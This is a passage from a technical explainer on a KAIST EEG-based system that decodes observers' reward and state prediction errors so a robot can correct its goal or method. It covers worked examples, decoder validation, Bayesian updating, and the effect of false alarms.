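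The partner played the wrong note half the time. Once participants noticed this, they expected right and wrong notes equally, so the SPE was 0.5 for both. If a successful melody is worth 1, the partner's wrong note gives an RPE of −0.5 in the shared condition and 0 in the individual one. The experiment was designed to study cooperation, but by these formulas it also varies the RPE while keeping the SPE constant.

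Musco and colleagues could tell from brain activity after an error whether the partner was human or a computer, but only when the goal was shared. In that condition, how people adjusted after a mistake was associated with activity in the same two regions for both partners. Reactions to human and machine errors therefore seem to overlap only partly, and a decoder trained on one might not work on the other. A volunteer watching a robot fetch somebody else's drink may also react differently from someone who is thirsty.

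### A wrong goal is also a surprise

NVA treats the RPE as a sign of a wrong goal and the SPE as a sign of a wrong method. To see where this works, suppose a thirsty person watches a robot and expects it to fetch water from the tap with probability 0.8, water from the fridge with probability 0.15 and coffee with probability 0.05. Water is worth 1 to them and coffee 0, and the task ends when the drink arrives.

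The SPE formula needs a small change first. In Gläscher and colleagues' experiment, $T$ was the probability of a new image after a button the participant had already pressed. Someone watching a robot doesn't choose its action, and the surprise lies mostly in which action it takes. Once the robot has set off for the fridge, nobody is surprised when it gets there. The example therefore replaces $T$ with the probability the person gave to the new situation before the robot acted:

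$$P(s'\mid s) = \sum_a \hat\pi(a\mid s)\,T(s,a,s')$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the person's own guess at the robot's policy. The expected value is $0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95$, and the errors are as follows.

| What the robot brings | Probability | Value | RPE | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water from the tap | 0.80 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Water from the fridge | 0.15 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Coffee | 0.05 | 0 | −0.95 | 0.95 |

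The fridge example fits NVA's interpretation well because it produces a large SPE and almost no RPE. The coffee example produces both errors, including the largest SPE in the table, so it doesn't fit well. According to KAIST, an AI that detects an SPE treats the goal as right and changes its method. If it applied that rule to the coffee example's SPE alone, it would look for a better way to fetch the coffee.

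This happens whenever a person expects the robot to do roughly what they want, because anything they don't want is then also unexpected. An SPE can indicate a wrong method only if no negative RPE occurs with it.

NVA could read the two signals together. An SPE alone would mean a wrong method, and a negative RPE would mean a wrong goal, with or without an SPE. KAIST reported a distinctive EEG pattern when both errors occurred together, which would make this possible. Even without a distinctive pattern, a decoder could give a separate yes or no for each error if the RPE and SPE combined additively on the scalp, as valence and surprise did in a small network that Fouragnan and colleagues found.

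KAIST's description implies that a wrong goal can also occur without an SPE, but whether that is possible depends on what counts as a state. Suppose the robot goes to the fridge, as expected, and takes out juice instead of water. The juice causes only an RPE if the state is just the robot's position, since every step was predictable, but it also causes an SPE if the state includes what the robot is holding. An engineer can choose the definition that suits the experiment, but the juice will probably surprise the person watching either way.

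Even with both signals, NVA could mistake a bad method for a wrong goal, because the method also affects the expected value. Suppose the person is sure that the robot will deliver the water in three steps, and it sets off on a route that takes six. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected value falls from 0.81 to 0.59, so the RPE is −0.22. The goal is right, but the negative RPE would give NVA grounds to search for a new one. The same applies if the robot carries the glass over the person's laptop. NVA could require a large negative RPE before it gave up on the goal, but a strongly disliked method would still produce one, and the EEG valence signal that Fouragnan and colleagues found did not reflect the size of the RPE.

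The sign of the RPE also matters. If the robot brings a drink that the person likes better than water, the SPE is large and the RPE is positive. The robot has misidentified the goal, but the person is unlikely to want it to start again. A decoder that used only the size of the RPE would treat this as a failure.

Both errors also depend on what the person expects, and people come to expect a robot's mistakes. If the robot has brought coffee so often that the person expects coffee with a probability of 0.95, the expected value is only 0.05. The next cup of coffee then produces an RPE of −0.05 and an SPE of 0.05, both too small to be useful even though the robot's goal is still wrong. But if the person can't predict the robot at all and ten moves seem equally likely, every move produces an SPE of 0.9, including the right one.

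So treating an RPE as a sign of a wrong goal and an SPE as a sign of a wrong method is a reasonable rule of thumb, though it doesn't follow from the definitions. It suits a robot that is usually right, as long as the person understands what the robot is doing and doesn't much mind how it does it. A decoder could also appear to use this rule while ignoring value. If wrong goals were rarer than wrong methods in the training data, the decoder could tell them apart by the amount of surprise alone.

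An experiment could guard against this by making the fridge and the coffee equally rare. If the tap has a probability of 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, the fridge and the coffee both have an SPE of 0.9, but the fridge has an RPE of 0.1 and the coffee has an RPE of −0.9. The researchers would also have to vary which drink the person wanted, because coffee and water look different and a decoder might learn to recognise the cup.

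## Recording the reactions and telling them apart

According to KAIST, the EEG of people watching the AI showed one pattern for goal errors, another for method errors, and a third when both happened at once. The team used deep learning to build the decoder from these recordings.

KAIST illustrated the patterns in its release but left out the number of participants, the electrodes, the time windows and the decoder's accuracy. It also didn't say whether the team had tested the decoder on people whose recordings weren't used to train it. Patterns that differ clearly on average can still be hard to tell apart in a single trial.

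Mi-jeong Kim reported from Microsoft's Korea Day on a joint study with 26 participants, but it isn't clearly the NVA experiment. The study examined whether AI could interpret differences in how people think, and Wang explained that people doing the same task can go through different mental processes. This differs from detecting whether someone objects to what an AI has just done, and the article describes the work on error reactions separately. Ha also uses "Neural Value Alignment" for a wider programme that includes research on how to train a type of neural network, so the project's name doesn't establish that the two studies are the same. Twenty-six participants would be an ordinary number for an EEG experiment, but neither KAIST's release nor the Korea Day article connects that number with the NVA experiment, so the two studies are best treated as separate.

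### Three games on a grid

Xu's master's thesis gives a better idea of how the team produced the two errors. Xu designed three games in which a robot moves around a grid. The first tested the effect of SPEs on actions, the second tested the effect of RPEs on goals, and the third combined the two in varying contexts. In a game like the first, the robot might take an odd route to the right square, while in one like the second, it might head for the wrong square. The 2026 paper may use newer recordings, so the thesis can't substitute for the published results.

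Xu found that decoding accuracy for SPEs and RPEs differed significantly across frequency bands and brain regions. An EEG signal mixes faster and slower rhythms, which researchers sort into bands such as theta, at about 4 to 8 cycles per second (hertz). Hoy and colleagues, for example, found that the response to surprising losses appeared in the theta band at the front of the head. If the two errors are easier to detect in different bands, they probably involve at least partly different brain activity.

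A comparison between the first two games would be weak evidence that a decoder can tell the two errors apart. If all the SPE trials came from the first game and all the RPE trials from the second, a decoder could sort them correctly just by detecting which game was being played. The games presumably differed in what was on the screen and what the participants had to think about. If everyone played them in the same order, the participants were also more tired in the second game, and the electrodes may have been making poorer contact. The third game is a better test if both errors occurred close together in it and on similar-looking screens.

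### From voltages to a decision

Before a decoder can classify a reaction, software has to clean the recording and find the relevant part. The settings below are typical of research on error reactions and aren't NVA's own.

The first step is to filter the recording. Error reactions are fairly slow, with most of their energy below about 10 hertz, so a filter might keep everything between 1 and 20 hertz. This removes slow drifts caused by sweat, the 50- or 60-hertz interference from mains power and much of the muscle activity. After an experiment, researchers can use a filter that draws on the recording both before and after each moment. A live system's filter can use only past data, so it delays the signal and slightly changes its shape. A decoder that does well on stored recordings may therefore do a little worse in real time.

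The next step is to deal with artefacts, signals that don't come from the brain. The eye acts like a small battery with its positive end at the front, and a blink can change the voltage at the forehead by 100 microvolts or more, many times the size of an error reaction. One remedy, independent component analysis, splits the recording into sources that vary independently, and the researchers discard those that seem to come from the eyes or muscles. Another is to put electrodes next to the eyes and subtract a suitable fraction of their signal from every other channel. The crudest is to discard any stretch where the voltage exceeds a fixed limit. Researchers can spare a few trials, but with this method a robot gets no feedback if its user blinks at the wrong moment.

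The software then cuts out the signal around the event, perhaps from 0.2 seconds before it to 0.8 seconds after, and subtracts the average voltage from before the event. With 32 electrodes and 250 samples a second, the part after the event contains 6,400 numbers. Averaging over 50-millisecond windows reduces these to 512.

To cut the EEG recording in the right place, the system must know when the event happened. This is easy on a grid, because the robot jumps from one square to the next and the computer logs the time. But a real robot arm moves smoothly. One observer may notice that it is going for the wrong cup after a fifth of a second, while another may need a full second, so their reactions will fall in different parts of the window. Li told Mi-jeong Kim that MSRA and the University of Tokyo had recorded EEG together with video from camera glasses to link brain signals to what the wearer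 was seeing. Recordings like these might help a decoder find the moment the wearer noticed something, though Li said their purpose was to understand the content of the video.

Training also requires a label for each stretch. Researchers can label trials by what the robot did, so that every trip to the wrong square counts as a goal error. They can also calculate the RPE and SPE from a model of what the person expected, as Gläscher and colleagues did in the scanner, or ask the person after each trial. All three methods sometimes give wrong labels. If a participant was daydreaming when the robot turned the wrong way, the trial will be labeled "error" even though there was no reaction, and the decoder will learn from a bad example.

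Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), one of the two methods that Xu combined, is the simplest way to turn labelled examples into a decoder. It gives each number in the stretch a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot x - b, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers from one trial, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average lists for trials with and without an error, and $\Sigma$ describes how the background activity varies and how strongly it correlates across electrodes and moments. A positive score means "error", and the threshold $b$ usually lies halfway between the two classes' average scores.

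In the earlier example, the response was 5 microvolts and the background activity had a standard deviation of 20. If errors and non-errors are equally common, a decoder that uses one electrode at one moment will be right only 55% of the time. A second electrode can help even if it picks up none of the response, as long as its background activity is similar to the first's. If the correlation between them is 0.9, LDA multiplies the second voltage by 0.9 and subtracts it from the first, which removes most of the shared background and raises the accuracy to 61%. Because an electrode can get a large weight this way without picking up the reaction, researchers can't assume that the reaction occurs in the places a decoder relies on.

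The other method in Xu's thesis, EEG-Conformer, is a neural network. It slides short filters along the recording, combines the electrodes, and then relates different moments of the signal using attention, the mechanism language models use to relate distant words. It can learn patterns that a weighted sum would miss, but it needs more computation and usually more data. Xu reported that combining it with LDA made decoding very fast without reducing accuracy. However, much of the delay comes from waiting for the brain's response. If the decoder uses the first 0.8 seconds after an event, faster computing can't give an answer sooner than that, and a robot that takes two steps a second will already have taken another one.

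### How much better than guessing

A decoder's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of guessing. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, a 2017 study in which people watched a robot respond to instructions, the simulated robot made a mistake in 11% of trials. A decoder that always answered "no error" would be right 89% of the time but would never catch a mistake. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of errors that the decoder catches and the share of correct actions that it recognises. The decoder that always answers "no error" scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

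In Myeong Hyeon Kim's thesis, Kim first tried a decoder on recordings from an earlier study that used a two-stage decision task, and reached 61.3% accuracy for SPEs and 58.4% for RPEs. If the classes were equally common, guessing would give 50%. Guessing would reach 58.4% about one time in 20 over 100 test trials, but almost never over 1,000. The decoder could easily be better than chance and still not be accurate enough for a robot. NVA also needs both answers at once. If two decoders with these accuracies made their mistakes independently, both would be right in 36% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing.

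Kim argued that two-stage tasks were too limited to produce realistic prediction errors, and designed a more realistic task in which the errors varied widely. Accuracy for RPEs in that task was 97.4%, a large improvement. Some of the improvement may be real, since people could react more strongly in a situation that resembles real life. But 97.4% is far above what researchers usually get from single error reactions, and Kim's abstract includes neither the chance level nor the validation method. It also has no matching figure for SPEs. Before treating the RPE figure as a measure of how well EEG reveals an RPE, one would want to know how common the errors were, whether good and bad outcomes looked different on the screen, and how Kim chose the test trials.

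The choice of test trials can greatly affect a decoder's measured accuracy. Within one person, researchers usually use cross-validation, in which they divide the trials into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth and repeat until every part has served as the test. If they assign trials to the parts at random, a test trial will often come from the same minute as several training trials. EEG drifts over a session, so trials close together resemble each other for reasons unrelated to errors. If mistakes come in runs, the decoder can use the drift to predict the label. Holding out whole blocks of trials, or a session from another day, is a fairer test. Researchers must also choose the electrodes and time windows without looking at the test trials, or information from those trials leaks into the training.

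A harder test is to leave out a whole person. With 20 participants, researchers train the decoder on 19 and test it on the remaining one, repeating this 20 times and leaving out a different person each time. The result estimates how well the decoder would work for a first-time user. Many systems compromise by training the decoder on other people first, then adapting it to a few minutes of the new user's data. All of these methods can produce a respectable accuracy, but they measure different things, so an accuracy figure for NVA would need to come with the method used to obtain it.

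### Right for the wrong reason

Even a decoder that passes a fair test with new people may not be detecting an error reaction. Suppose the correct target in a game is always on the left and the wrong one on the right. Participants' eyes follow the robot, the eye signal differs between left and right, and the decoder learns which way people looked. This also works on new participants, because their eyes move the same way. In subtler cases, someone who expected the robot to turn left may glance left when it goes right, or may frown, which produces strong electrical signals from the forehead muscles.

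A decoder can also get the answer from what people see. According to Microsoft Research Asia, Wang and colleagues have decoded broad visual features, such as colours and simple moving scenes, from EEG. They have also built EEG2Video, a model that reconstructs video clips from viewers' brain activity. A decoder that can recover that much of a picture could probably also distinguish coffee from water.

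The robot study with 11% errors avoids this problem neatly. Participants only watched. They saw the robot's starting position for one second, then an instruction, such as to move the robot to the right, then a cross to look at for one second, and then a one-second video of the robot moving. The researchers had recorded one video for each of the three movements (forward, left and right). The video of the robot moving right was therefore correct after one instruction and wrong after another, so recognising the video would not help a decoder detect errors. The remaining weakness is that errors were rare, so the design doesn't separate a reaction to a mistake from a reaction to something unusual.

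The same idea would suit NVA. A single video could show a robot taking water from the fridge. This is a goal error for a participant who asked for coffee, a method error for one who asked for water and expected it to come from the tap, and no error for one who asked for water and expected it to come from the fridge. Since the video is the same each time, any difference in the EEG after it begins must come from what the participant wanted or expected, or from how their eyes and muscles reacted.

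To check whether a decoder relies on signals from the eyes and muscles, researchers can train a second one on the eye channels alone. If the second does nearly as well, the first may be reading eye movements. Those movements could still be useful to an engineer, since a glance at the tap is quite good evidence that someone expected water from it, but a camera could detect the glance without electrodes.

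For systems that add EEG to an existing source of information, *Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) proposes a further check. It starts by measuring how much the EEG improves each individual prediction:

$$G_s = \ell(p_b, y) - \ell(p_f, y)$$

In this formula, $p_b$ is the existing system's prediction, $p_f$ is the prediction with EEG added, $y$ is the right answer and $\ell$ is a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Suppose a camera system gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, and adding EEG raises this to 0.7. With the commonly used logarithmic loss, the gain is 0.15. The second measure, $G_m$, tests whether the gain depends on each trial's own EEG. The researchers randomly shuffle the EEG recordings so that each trial gets one from another trial, then predict again. If the probability is still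 0.7, the brain's reaction to the event contributed nothing, and the improvement must have come from something else, such as the combined system's extra training.

Reassigning the recordings takes little effort and detects several kinds of false success, but not those caused by eye movements or visual differences. These are part of the recording, so reassignment breaks their link with the right answer just as it would for a true error reaction.

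### New people and new devices

Chiang's *A Closed-loop Adaptive Brain-computer Interface Framework* describes large differences in EEG between users and even between sessions with the same user. Skulls differ in thickness, brains differ in how they fold, and the electrode cap sits in a slightly different place each time. A BCI therefore usually needs a long calibration before each use.

Calibration would be particularly awkward for NVA, because the robot has to make mistakes while the user watches. If it makes one move every five seconds for an hour and 11% of its moves are wrong, the user will see about 80 mistakes. If those are split evenly between wrong goals and wrong methods, there will be about 40 examples of each. A decoder with 512 inputs can easily find coincidental patterns in so few examples. Calibration would go faster if the robot made mistakes more often, but the user would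 come to expect them and the reactions would weaken.

Data from other people could shorten the calibration if the decoder could use them. Li called transfer between people and devices a main research problem for MSRA. Its difficulty probably depends on what the model has to detect. A seizure, which EEG models detect far better than an imagined letter, often produces large, rhythmic activity that lasts many seconds. An imagined letter has no obvious start and perhaps no consistent pattern. An error reaction is probably between the two in difficulty. It is small and brief, but it follows an event, and its general shape is similar in most people.

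MSRA hopes to improve transfer with a foundation model, a large model that learns from many kinds of EEG data and can then perform many tasks. Developers have often built a separate model for each task, such as detecting seizures or classifying sleep. MSRA's model combines EEG analysis with a large language model, so a user can supply a recording and ask in ordinary words whether it contains a seizure. At the Korea Day, Wang said a foundation model had raised average performance by 5.4 percentage points in the team's experiments.

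Mi-jeong Kim's report of the talk doesn't include the tasks or the model that Wang's team used for comparison, so the average gain of 5.4 points is hard to interpret. It would remove more than half of the errors if the comparison model was 90% accurate, but only 12% of them if it was 55% accurate. The average could also combine a large gain on sleep with none on error reactions. KAIST didn't say whether NVA's decoder uses the foundation model, so the gain can't count as evidence about NVA.

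The supply of data limits such models. Li put the largest public EEG dataset at about 10,000 hours and thought that a hundredfold increase would make more tasks possible. MSRA has recently used more than 10,000 hours of recordings that Temple University Hospital in the United States released for research. Hospital recordings can teach a model what EEG looks like in general, including blinks and bad electrodes, but they are unlikely to contain many reactions to a robot's mistakes, so researchers would have to record those separately. Li also pointed out that EEG is personal data and that some countries restrict its transfer abroad, which makes it harder to pool recordings across countries.

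Wang expects that earbud-shaped devices will eventually measure brain signals for everyday services. People would presumably wear earbuds more willingly than a cap. But the early response to bad outcomes is strongest over the front and middle of the scalp, well away from the ears, so a decoder trained on full-cap recordings would lose the electrodes it probably depends on most.

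## How the AI corrects its goal or its method

NVA works in a loop. The AI makes a move, the person watching reacts, the decoder labels the reaction, and the AI uses the label to revise its plan before it moves again.

KAIST described two kinds of revision. After an SPE, the AI assumes its goal is right and changes its strategy for reaching it. After an RPE, it assumes its goal is wrong and searches again for what the person wanted. In RL terms, the AI keeps its reward and changes its policy after an SPE. After an RPE, it changes its reward and then usually needs a new policy too. If a robot brings someone a bottle of water from the fridge and detects an SPE, it might fill a glass at the tap instead. If it detects an RPE, it might take the bottle to a guest.

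KAIST didn't explain in its release what the AI does when it detects both errors at once. It mentions correcting the goal and the action "simultaneously" in a figure caption, which suggests that the AI changes both, but gives no procedure. It would make sense to settle the goal first, because the best method often depends on it.

The release also contains no update rules, so it is unclear how strongly one report changes the AI's plan or how the AI picks a new goal after rejecting the old one. Xu's 2023 master's thesis, *A BCI-guided human-robot value alignment framework with action-goal inference*, starts from goal–action ambiguity, and its title suggests that the robot infers the action and the goal together. *Decoding Human Prediction Errors for Human-Robot Value Alignment* (Xu and Lee, 2024), a five-page conference paper, focuses on decoding. One natural way to infer the goal and the method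 together is to keep a probability for every combination of the two and update all of them after each report.

### One alarm or several labels

A small example shows why the label matters in such an update, though it is not the algorithm in the team's paper. A person picks up a cup, and a robot considers two goals (water for that person or for a guest) and two methods (the tap or a bottle from the fridge). Each of the four combinations starts with a probability of 0.25. The robot fills a glass at the tap and brings it to the person.

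The decoder has four labels: no error, method error, goal error and both errors. It gives the right label 70% of the time and each of the wrong ones 10% of the time. Here it reports a method error. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person wanted the water for themselves but from the fridge is now

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.25}{0.7 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.1 \times 0.25} = 0.70$$

A plain error alarm has only two outputs. Suppose it goes off after 70% of mistakes and after 30% of correct moves. When it goes off, the same combination gets a probability of only

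$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.25}{3 \times 0.7 \times 0.25 + 0.3 \times 0.25} \approx 0.29$$

and so do the other two combinations that the robot hasn't tried.

| What the person wants | Before | After "method error" | After a plain alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water for themselves, from the tap (tried) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Water for themselves, from the fridge | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Water for the guest, from the tap | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
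| Water for the guest, from the fridge | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

The comparison slightly favors the four-label decoder because it is also better at detecting mistakes. After a mistake, it gives one of its three error labels 90% of the time. But an alarm with the same 90% hit rate would only raise each alternative to 0.30, so the robot would still have no basis for choosing among them.

The same calculation works for a robot that gets only one of NVA's two signals. For example, the robot might learn only whether the decoder labeled the goal as wrong. That information is right 80% of the time, because one of the three possible wrong labels is still correct about the goal. The next table shows how often the robot's second attempt would be right with each kind of feedback, averaged over everything the person might want, if the robot always chose the most probable combination.

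| Feedback on the first attempt | Second attempt right |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Plain alarm, 70% hits and 30% false alarms | 35% |
| Plain alarm, 90% hits and 30% false alarms | 40% |
| Goal signal only | 40% |
| Method signal only | 40% |
| All four labels | 70% |

The row for the method signal assumes that the signal is unaffected by the goal. A real SPE probably would be affected, because a wrong goal is usually surprising too. Used on its own, the SPE would behave more like the plain alarm.

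The robot's estimate can also become more certain than the decoder's. If the robot now brings the bottle and the decoder reports no error, the probability of that combination of goal and method rises from 0.70 to 0.94. If the decoder reports another method error, the two reports contradict each other, because there are only two methods. The tap and the fridge then each have a probability of 0.44, so the probability that the robot has the right recipient is still 0.88.

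Li may have meant this when telling Mi-jeong Kim that the system can work even when it misreads some of a person's intentions.

Telling goal errors from method errors saves more attempts when there are more goals and methods. Suppose there are five equally likely goals, each with the same four equally likely methods, and the decoder never makes a mistake. If the decoder reports only that something is wrong, the robot has to work through 20 combinations and needs 10.5 attempts on average to find the right one. If it reports on the goal and the method separately, the robot can test a new goal and a new method in each attempt and keep whichever is right, which takes 3.5 attempts on average.

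This also shows roughly how much the missing rule for double errors matters. People may not care about the method while the goal is wrong, in which case the robot would have to find the goal before it learned anything about the method. It would then need 4.5 attempts on average, which is one more than before but still less than half as many as with the alarm.

### Changes of mind and missing reports

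A robot that only keeps multiplying probabilities becomes overconfident, a weakness it would share with Ghose and colleagues' robot. In the example, every "no error" report multiplies the odds in favour of the current combination by seven. If the person changes their mind after ten such reports, the robot needs ten "goal error" reports in a row before it gives the new goal the same probability as the old one.

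One standard remedy is to allow for a change of mind before each update:

$$b_{\text{new}}(g,m) = (1-h)\,b(g,m) + \frac{h}{4}$$

Here $b(g,m)$ is the robot's probability for goal $g$ with method $m$, and $h$ is the chance that the person has started afresh with one of the four combinations. With $h$ at 0.05, the robot's confidence levels off at about 99%, however many times the decoder reports no error. When the goal changes, successive "goal error" reports raise the probability of the new goal to 9%, then 44%, then 84%, and the robot switches after the third report.

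Three reports may still be too many. If the robot gets one report per delivery, it will bring the water to the wrong person three times, and most people would have spoken up by then. The decoder also gives three correct labels in a row only 34% of the time. A larger $h$ would speed up the correction, and above 0.35 a single report would be enough, but a single wrong label would then make the robot abandon a correct goal.

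If a blink ruins the recording, the robot gets no report and should leave its probabilities unchanged, apart from the small allowance for a change of mind. Missing reports then only slow the robot down. If half of them are missing, it needs twice as many moves on average to collect the same number of reports. If the robot instead treated a missing report as approval, the probability of the combination it had just tried would rise from 0.25 to 0.70 in the example, even if the person was annoyed.

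### What the team simulated

KAIST reported that, in the simulations, NVA adapted faster than existing approaches when the person's goal suddenly changed and when some of the neural feedback was missing. For the change of goal, KAIST compared the model that used both signals with models that used only one of them and with a model that used only observed behaviour. The full model adapted fastest and was best at reducing mismatches between the person and the AI.

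The release has no numbers for any of this. KAIST didn't say how many moves the full model saved, how much feedback was missing, how the algorithm handled the gaps, or whether the test with missing feedback included the models with a single signal. The release also doesn't describe the task, which may have been a grid like the one in Xu's thesis.

Almost any simulation with two informative signals would favour the model that received both, so the order in which the models finished isn't surprising. In the worked example, a robot with all four labels gets its second attempt right 70% of the time and a robot with one signal 40%, because each signal covers half of the problem. The size of the gain would be more informative, and it depends heavily on how accurate the simulated decoder was. If the decoder was right only about 60% of the time for each signal, as in Myeong Hyeon Kim's first test,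 and its mistakes were independent, the second attempt would be right about 36% of the time with both signals and about 30% with one, a difference a user might not notice.

How well the baselines perform also depends on details that KAIST left out. A model that relies on behaviour can do well only if the simulated person's actions are informative. If the simulated person mostly watched, as the participants in the EEG recordings did, the model had little information to use. The comparison with the RPE-only model is harder to predict. The RPE matters most after a change of goal, and a robot that already knows the person prefers the tap may not need the SPE. The SPE would help more if the new goal also required a new method.

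*Decision-Aligned Value Learning for Selective Adoption of EEG Fusion in Human-Robot Collaboration* points out that adding EEG to an existing perception system can improve overall performance without improving every decision. Likewise, NVA could adapt faster on average and still, in some runs, drop a correct goal because of a wrong label. Anyone thinking of using NVA would want to know how often that happens.

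### The simulated person

In a simulation, the researchers know exactly what the simulated person wants and can change it at a chosen moment. They can run the same situation thousands of times, vary the decoder's accuracy, and remove one signal while keeping everything else fixed. None of this is easy with volunteers, who get tired and whose real goals the researchers can only assign or ask about. A simulation is therefore a good way to test whether an update rule works, provided the reports behave as the researchers assume.

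KAIST didn't say where the simulated reactions came from. The simplest method is to calculate the RPE and SPE from the formulas, then change some of the labels at random to imitate a decoder's mistakes. This method can easily overstate how reliable the feedback is. If every step in a wrong direction had the same 70% chance of producing a correct "goal error" label, the robot could become almost certain of its mistake within a few steps.

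Real reactions probably wouldn't keep coming like that. If later rewards count in full, so that $\gamma$ is 1, the RPEs over a whole journey add up to a fixed total:

$$\sum_t \big[r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] = \sum_t r_t - V(s_0)$$

The values in between cancel, so the RPEs add up to the total reward minus the value the person expected at the start, $V(s_0)$. Suppose the person expected a drink worth 0.95 on average and the robot brings coffee, worth 0. The RPEs then add up to −0.95, whether the robot takes two steps or fifty. If its first wrong turn lowers the person's expectation to 0.20, that step has an RPE of −0.75, and the RPEs of the remaining steps add up to only −0.20. The robot gets one good chance to detect the goal error, because after that the person mostly expects what they see.

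Gaps in the feedback raise a similar problem. A simulation would probably remove reports at random, but a real person's reports might go missing when they matter most. For example, someone who jumps up because the robot is about to spill water on a laptop produces a burst of muscle activity, which could ruin the recording of a very strong reaction.

Researchers can make a simulation more realistic by using recorded brain activity instead of calculated reactions. *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* describes a hypothetical task like this. A learning algorithm receives its current position in a sequence of actions and neural activity from a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in judging value. It has to learn the sequence that would earn the reward the monkey chose. The recordings contain the noise of real brain activity.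 But the monkey made its choice in a different task, so the algorithm's actions can't affect the monkey's brain responses.

### What happens when the person is really there

In a live loop, the AI's corrections change the person's expectations, which determine their next reaction. A correction can look like a new mistake. For example, a robot is heading for the coffee machine, but the person wants water and thinks there is a 0.9 probability that it will carry on. The robot detects the goal error and turns towards the tap. If water is worth 1 and coffee 0, this causes an RPE of +0.9, because the outcome is much better than the person expected, and an SPE of 0.9, because the turn itself was unexpected. A robot that used only the SPE would infer that it had the right goal and the wrong method, and might look for another way to get water when it was already doing what the person wanted.

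How well the robot corrects itself could also affect the strength of the brain signal. The person's reactions should stay strong while mistakes are rare, but if the robot often gets the correction wrong, the person comes to expect mistakes and the reactions become weaker and harder to decode. Two robots with slightly different decoders might then end up performing very differently. A simulation would miss this effect unless the simulated person learned about the robot as real people do.

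*Toward brain-trained humanoid robots*, a review, notes that researchers have typically recorded error and reward signals from people observing a robot, for example while they judged the movements of a virtual one. KAIST's description of its own recordings fits this pattern. But a person sharing a kitchen with a robot would also be chopping vegetables and making mistakes of their own, and their brain reacts to those mistakes too. If they drop a spoon just as the robot reaches the fridge, the robot may take that reaction as a sign that it shouldn't have gone there.

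A live loop could also let NVA improve its decoder during use. Chiang describes a BCI that uses the ErrP to tune its own classifier while someone is using it. The user can start with a model trained on other people, or on their own earlier sessions, and skip the tiring calibration. In NVA, if the robot switches from the fridge to the tap and the reaction disappears, the decoder's "method error" label was probably right, and the recording can become a new training example. But the reaction might also disappear because the person stopped paying attention, in which case the decoder could learn from a false label.

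### How much of it happened in real time

In its release, KAIST describes the EEG measurements, the return of the decoded signals to the AI and the AI's correction of its own behaviour as happening in "real time". People took part in the measurements, but KAIST described no session in which a person's brain reaction changed what the AI did next while that person was watching. KAIST also writes, more cautiously, that the research "demonstrates the possibility" of AI systems correcting themselves in this way, which fits the evidence better.

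Press coverage doesn't report a live test. The summary of Uko's New Atlas article describes the system as "potentially" allowing an AI to correct itself in real time. Mi-jeong Kim's report from the Korea Day mentions the work with KAIST, but the demonstrations it describes were of other technology, including software for making slides and a shared memory for teams.

To work in real time, the system has to finish the whole loop before the robot's next move makes the person's reaction useless. If recording and processing each reaction took a second, a robot that waited for every one would take 20 seconds longer on a 20-step route. If it kept moving, the reactions to successive steps could overlap, and the robot would have to work out which step the person disliked. It could save time by pausing only where the routes to different goals separate, since the reaction to a step that serves every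 goal can't show that the robot has the wrong one.

The researchers could run a fairly simple live test of the correction step by giving each participant a goal and a preferred method, then counting the moves an AI needed to find both. In some rounds, the AI would use the participant's own decoded reactions. In others, it would use labels from another participant's session, and nobody would be told which rounds were which. If the AI did equally well with the other participant's labels, its improvement would have come from trying alternatives, not from reading the person's brain. A third set of rounds, with one button for "wrong goal" and another for "wrong method", would show how much less accurate decoded reactions are than button presses.

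## What happens when the decoder is wrong

A decoder can be right about 80% of a robot's steps and still be wrong most of the times it reports an error. This happens when the robot seldom makes mistakes, which is how a household robot ought to be. Suppose 5% of its steps are errors. The decoder catches 80% of the errors (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 80% of the good steps (its specificity). Over 1,000 steps, that gives:

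| | Robot was wrong | Robot was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder reports an error | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Decoder reports no error | 10 | 760 | 770 |

Only 40 of the 230 alarms are real, or about 17%. Good steps are 19 times as common as errors, so even a modest false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. A robot that changed its plan at every alarm would interrupt 190 good steps to catch 40 bad ones. On a 20-step route with no errors, it would have about a 1% chance of arriving without a false alarm.

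This problem tends to be hard to see in experiments because the robots make so many mistakes. In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials* (Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz, 2019), 15 people steered a robot arm towards a target, and the arm halted unexpectedly in 30% of trials. The decoder ran live, with a true positive rate of 70% and a true negative rate of 86.8%. If those rates apply to whole trials, about 69% of its alarms were real. If the arm had halted in only 5% of trials, about 22% would have been real.

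Researchers choose such rates partly to get enough errors for training, but they can't go much higher. *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface*, a study of brain-controlled spelling, fixed the rate at 20% because earlier work strongly implied that errors must be infrequent to produce clear reactions. However, when errors are less frequent, any one alarm is more likely to be false.

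*Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters* (Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder, 2012) measured how false alarms affect spelling. Eleven people spelled by attending to groups of letters, and then single letters, that flashed on a screen. The software displayed its guess for a second. If the decoder detected an error reaction, the software cancelled the guess and started that selection again. With the better of two decoders, average speed rose from 1.7 to 2.2 characters a minute.

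Error detection mostly helped people whose speller often guessed wrong. When the speller was right only 65% of the time, error detection more than doubled the speed. It slowed people down when the speller was more than 95% accurate with the stronger decoder, or more than 90% accurate with the weaker one. The researchers had tuned both decoders to give false alarms on at most about 5% of correct guesses, a quarter of the rate in the example above. The 95% figure is approximate because it comes from lines fitted to scattered data, but it suggests that even a fairly cautious decoder does little for a machine that errs one time in twenty. A false alarm in the speller only makes the user repeat a selection, whereas in NVA it could make the AI abandon a correct goal.

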